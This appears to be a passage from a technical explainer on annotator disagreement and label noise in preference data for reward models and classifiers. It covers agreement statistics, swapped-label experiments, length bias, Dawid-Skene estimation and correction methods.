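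Besides training a chatbot to earn high rewards, the developer can have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N selection. For some tasks, such as mathematics, a program can check the answers without a reward model. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no program can verify that a story is engaging, so developers still collect human comparisons.

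### How often people choose the same answer

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, coders chose the same summary 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports about the same rate of agreement among its coders, and 77% among a second group who had taken no screening test.

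The figure is lower for HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic dataset still used in many experiments. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that Anthropic's researchers and the annotators agreed 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the annotators mislabeled 37% of pairs. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about a quarter of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the 37% error rate.

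In newer studies, agreement varies with the question people are asked. It was close to 80% in *TaP* (2025), where people could also choose a tie. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons, but they calculated it after keeping only the three annotations that agreed most for each comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three differed widely. Such selection can produce agreement even when people answer at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will match, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. For an earlier dataset in the same series, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa for helpfulness that rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality measures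 that included the same kind of selection. The lower figure is a better guide to how far two people would agree.

People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Asking people to explain a choice is a weak check on it. Wu had 50 people make 20 comparisons each between AI answers, and in four of them showed people the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People didn't object to 91% of these swaps, and the justifications they wrote were about as long as those for their real choices. This is poor evidence that recorded choices are wrong, since nobody swaps answers in ordinary labelling, but it does show that a sensible explanation doesn't prove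 a label is right.

### What random errors do

Suppose every careful reader would prefer answer A to answer B, but coders pick the wrong answer at random on 10% of pairs. With enough data, the reward model will score A 2.2 points above B, the lead at which the formula gives A a 90% chance of being chosen. If coders are wrong on 30% of pairs, the lead shrinks to 0.85 points. A still ranks first as long as coders are wrong less than half the time.

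More labels can make up for much of the effect of random errors. When two answers are close in quality, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of labels that are wrong through random error. A developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels if e is 20%, and 6.25 times as many if it is 30%.

The same formula can help decide whether to pay three people to judge each pair. If two coders make errors independently and agree 73% of the time, each is wrong about 16% of the time. By the formula, 30,000 pairs with one label each are then worth about 13,900 perfect labels. Using the same 30,000 judgements for majority votes on 10,000 pairs lowers the error rate to 7%, but those labels are worth only about 7,400 perfect ones.

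OpenAI's 2020 team usually collected a single label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, even though a majority of three coders matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one coder. The team also drew 10% to 20% of each coder's comparisons from a shared pool, which is enough to measure agreement. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but dropping them mostly made it worse.

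### Experiments with swapped labels

Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. The average margin by which preferred answers outscored rejected ones halved at 16% swapped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and the small model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped.

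Wu concludes that the usual accuracy test misses serious damage. The smaller lead is weak evidence for that, because random errors can shrink every lead without changing the ranking, as with manifesto scores. Changes in the ranking are better evidence. The small model reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs with 10% of labels swapped, and on 20% with 30% swapped.

Random errors also made the reward depend more on answer length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with no added swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. A plausible reason is that length is easy to detect even in noisy data, while accuracy is subtle and becomes hard to detect sooner as errors increase.

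In a best-of-N test with up to 64 answers per prompt, the benefit of selection shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The faulty reward models' scores for the selected answers still rose with N, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two even if all the scores are random. Rising rewards therefore do not prove that a chatbot is improving. The test measured quality with the reward model trained without added swaps, so it could not detect faults that were already in HH-RLHF.

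Another experiment, in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), found a moderate effect. A reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench tests fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when the researchers made 25% of the training labels random. Since a random label is right about half the time, this reversed only about one label in eight. Wang and colleagues warn that RewardBench contains accidental clues, such as different formatting for right and wrong mathematical answers, so a model could keep a good score without judging quality well.

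The effect of label errors also depends on the training method. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compared the Bradley-Terry approach with ordinary classifiers that learn to tell winning answers from losing ones. Bradley-Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the agreement figures above suggest that many real datasets have a higher error rate.

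Wu also reversed every label among the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, and this nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad. Reversing the 30% with the largest leads did much less damage. Coders who hesitate over close pairs split roughly evenly, which correctly trains the model to score the answers as about equally good. Wu's reversals instead trained it to consistently prefer the wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that hesitation over close pairs is dangerous.

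### Errors that point the same way

Coders often share a preference, such as for longer or more confident answers. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but one is 100 words longer, and coders choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will add about 0.4 points to an answer's score for 100 extra words. A developer who then uses the model to choose between equally accurate answers will get the longer one every time, even though coders chose it only 60% of the time.

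The rule can even outweigh accuracy. Suppose coders choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one of equal length 73% of the time, which makes accuracy worth one point. In the training data, where lengths differ by about 100 words, the accurate answer still gets the higher reward. But an inaccurate answer that is 300 words longer gains 1.2 points for length, so it gets a higher reward than the accurate one. Perhaps no coder saw such a pair, but a chatbot that writes thousands of answers during training will sometimes produce a long, inaccurate answer like this, and the reward will make such answers more common.

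Adding labels from the same coders only makes the estimate of 0.4 points more precise. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, divide a classifier's error into error in the labels and error in learning them. More data reduces only the second. They compared classifiers trained on a small language model's labels with classifiers trained on reference labels. On a set of political texts called Manifestos, F1 averaged over categories was 60.6 with the model's labels and 79.4 with the reference labels. On tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the scores were 56.5 and 75.2. Both the labelling model and the classifiers trained on its labels did badly on rare categories, and the classifiers' results levelled off early as the training set grew.

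*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found a similar result with preference pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. The unchecked labels may have shared a bias, or they may have repeated what the model already knew.

Developers can reduce a model's bias toward long answers by balancing the training data for length. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, found that differences in length between preferred and rejected answers distorted what their models learned. Their best training mixture, which included legal pairs balanced for length, raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained model, though some of that gain came from other pairs in the mixture. Most of the untrained models they tested gave short answers higher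 scores, partly because a common scoring method adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's words, so every extra word lowers the total. Length bias can therefore come from the scoring formula as well as from coders.

### Label errors and classifiers

Oschatz and colleagues based their advice to aim for an alpha of 0.8 on a simulation that examined different types of coder error. They created documents with known true labels and had five simulated coders judge them from three features. The concept of interest appeared in 20% of the documents. Some coders made random slips. Others gave a feature the wrong weight, either each in their own way or all in the same way.

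Shared errors lowered F1 at every level of alpha. When the coders had different habits, the habits largely cancelled out, and F1 was higher than with random slips at the same alpha. The researchers advise avoiding both kinds of systematic error "at all costs", but their results suggest that a team of coders with varied habits can produce better training data than a more uniform team with the same alpha.

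The study also compared three ways of building a training set: one coder per document, a majority vote, and keeping only documents on which all coders agreed. It recommends either of the first two. Keeping only unanimous documents removes the hard cases from both training and testing, so the classifier looks better than it is. With an alpha of 0.4 and shared errors, the measured F1 was on average 0.15 to 0.2 too high. The comparison shows which method gives the most accurate test score, but not necessarily which gives the best classifier.

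Real classifiers may gain little from better labels. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel the difficult prompts in AIMS, 27.5% of the prompts switched between harmful and safe. Training on the new labels rather than the old ones raised a classifier's mean F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding people's descriptions of what the user wanted raised it to 0.822. The first gain is about as large as the margin of error they report for similar averages. The base model had also scored 0.802 before any training on these prompts, so it could already do most of what the labels could train it to do. The result is encouraging for the new labels, but it is weak evidence of how much wrong labels harm a classifier that depends on them more.

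An older study of comment moderation also found small gains from adding clean labels. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) trained a classifier on noisy labels that were 95% accurate and then on clean ones. The second step improved AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, by 0.6%. When the noisy labels were 95.5% accurate and came from better simulated raters, the gain was only 0.1%.

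### Finding the better coder without reference labels

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each coder is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with a guess about every item, uses the guesses to estimate each coder's error rates, and then uses those rates to improve the guesses. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

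Suppose coders A, B and C label 100 chatbot answers as harmful or harmless.

| Who flags the answer | Answers | Majority vote | Probability of harm after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22 | harmful | 99.5% |
| A and one other | 16 | harmful | 93% |
| B and C | 2 | harmful | 36% |
| A alone | 3 | harmless | 44% |
| B alone or C alone | 24 | harmless | 3% |
| Nobody | 33 | harmless | 0.2% |

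The majority vote gives a first guess of 40 harmful answers and 60 harmless ones. If that guess is right, A flags 95% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones, while B and C each flag 80% of the harmful answers and 20% of the harmless ones. The figures for B and C assume that each flagged eight of the 16 answers that A and one other labeler flagged, and 12 of the 24 that only B or only C flagged.

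The method then recalculates the probability that each answer is harmful. For the two answers that only B and C flagged, it multiplies the share of harmful answers by the chance that A would miss a harmful answer and B and C would both catch it: 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128. The same calculation for a harmless answer gives 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0228. The probability of harm is therefore 0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.0228), or 36%, so the method labels both answers harmless, against the majority, because A is more reliable.

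A second round uses these probabilities to grade the coders again. The probability falls to 25% for the answers that only B and C flagged and rises to 54% for those that only A flagged, so A's label is now the more probable one whenever B and C both disagree with it.

All this depends on the coders making their mistakes independently. Suppose that another 100 answers include 30 harmful ones and 20 frank but harmless ones about medicines. A labels everything correctly. B and C had the same trainer, and both flag the medical answers along with the harmful ones. The majority vote then finds 50 harmful answers. Measured against it, B and C are perfect and A catches only 60%. The method therefore gives the medical answers a 100% probability of being harmful, and further rounds change nothing. It estimates a harm rate of 50% instead of 30% and gives A, the only accurate coder, the lowest accuracy.

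With three coders and two labels, the data cannot reveal this problem. The method estimates seven numbers (the share of harmful answers and two error rates for each coder) from a table with only seven independent frequencies, leaving none to test whether the coders' mistakes are independent. A fourth coder raises the frequencies to 15 and the estimates to nine, which leaves some room for that test. But if the fourth coder had the same trainer as B and C, the test might still miss the problem. An expert who checked a few of the medical answers would find the mistake quickly.

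Most manifestos had only one coder, and most preference comparisons have only one labeller, so the method works only on the part of the data that several people labelled.

### Repairing labels one at a time

Matrix correction lowered model A's estimated harm rate from 8.75% to 5% without changing any labels. If the coders read 10,000 answers, they flagged 875, of which 400 were harmful and 475 were not. The correction gives the number of false alarms but doesn't identify them, so a classifier trained on the 875 flagged answers would still learn from the 475 false alarms.

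Loss correction builds the coders' error rates into the training loss. These coders catch 80% of harmful answers and flag 5% of harmless ones. If the classifier gives an answer a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance that a coder would flag it is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.5%. The program compares the coder's label with 6.5% instead of 2%. This lowers the penalty for a flag from 3.9 to 2.7, so a mistaken flag changes the classifier less. For preferences, the developer can adjust the Bradley-Terry probability in the same way for the share of reversed choices.

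This works well if the error rates are right and apply equally to every item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that the rates vary, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A single rate would correct easy items too much and hard ones too little. It also would not remove a preference for longer answers that labelers share, because that preference reverses the labels on only some pairs, in a pattern the model can learn.

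Soft labels record doubt about each item. If three of five coders flag an answer, the classifier trains towards 60% instead of 100%. If three of five prefer answer A, the reward model trains towards scoring A 0.4 points higher, instead of widening the gap indefinitely. The probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method can also serve as soft labels. Soft labels are useful when coders are unsure or divided, but the medical answers in the last example would get a soft label of 100%.

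Relabelling is slower but can correct the label itself. Lu and Smith had their labelling model judge each text several times with different worked examples, and used human labels wherever its answers differed. F1 rose from 60.6 to 78.0 on the political texts and from 56.5 to 74.1 on the tweets, recovering more than nine-tenths of the loss. Replacing the labels the model was least confident about raised F1 only to 62.5 and 61.4. Differences between the model's answers were a better guide to errors than its confidence, but they cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

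A developer who suspects that the coders share a taste, such as one for longer answers, should test the reward model for it. Experts could choose 100 pairs of answers in which the better answer is longer and 100 in which it is shorter. If the reward model picks the better answer in 95 of the first group and 70 of the second, the difference comes largely from length. The developer should run this test before training a chatbot against the reward model, and again afterwards on the new chatbot's answers, which may be longer than any the coders compared.
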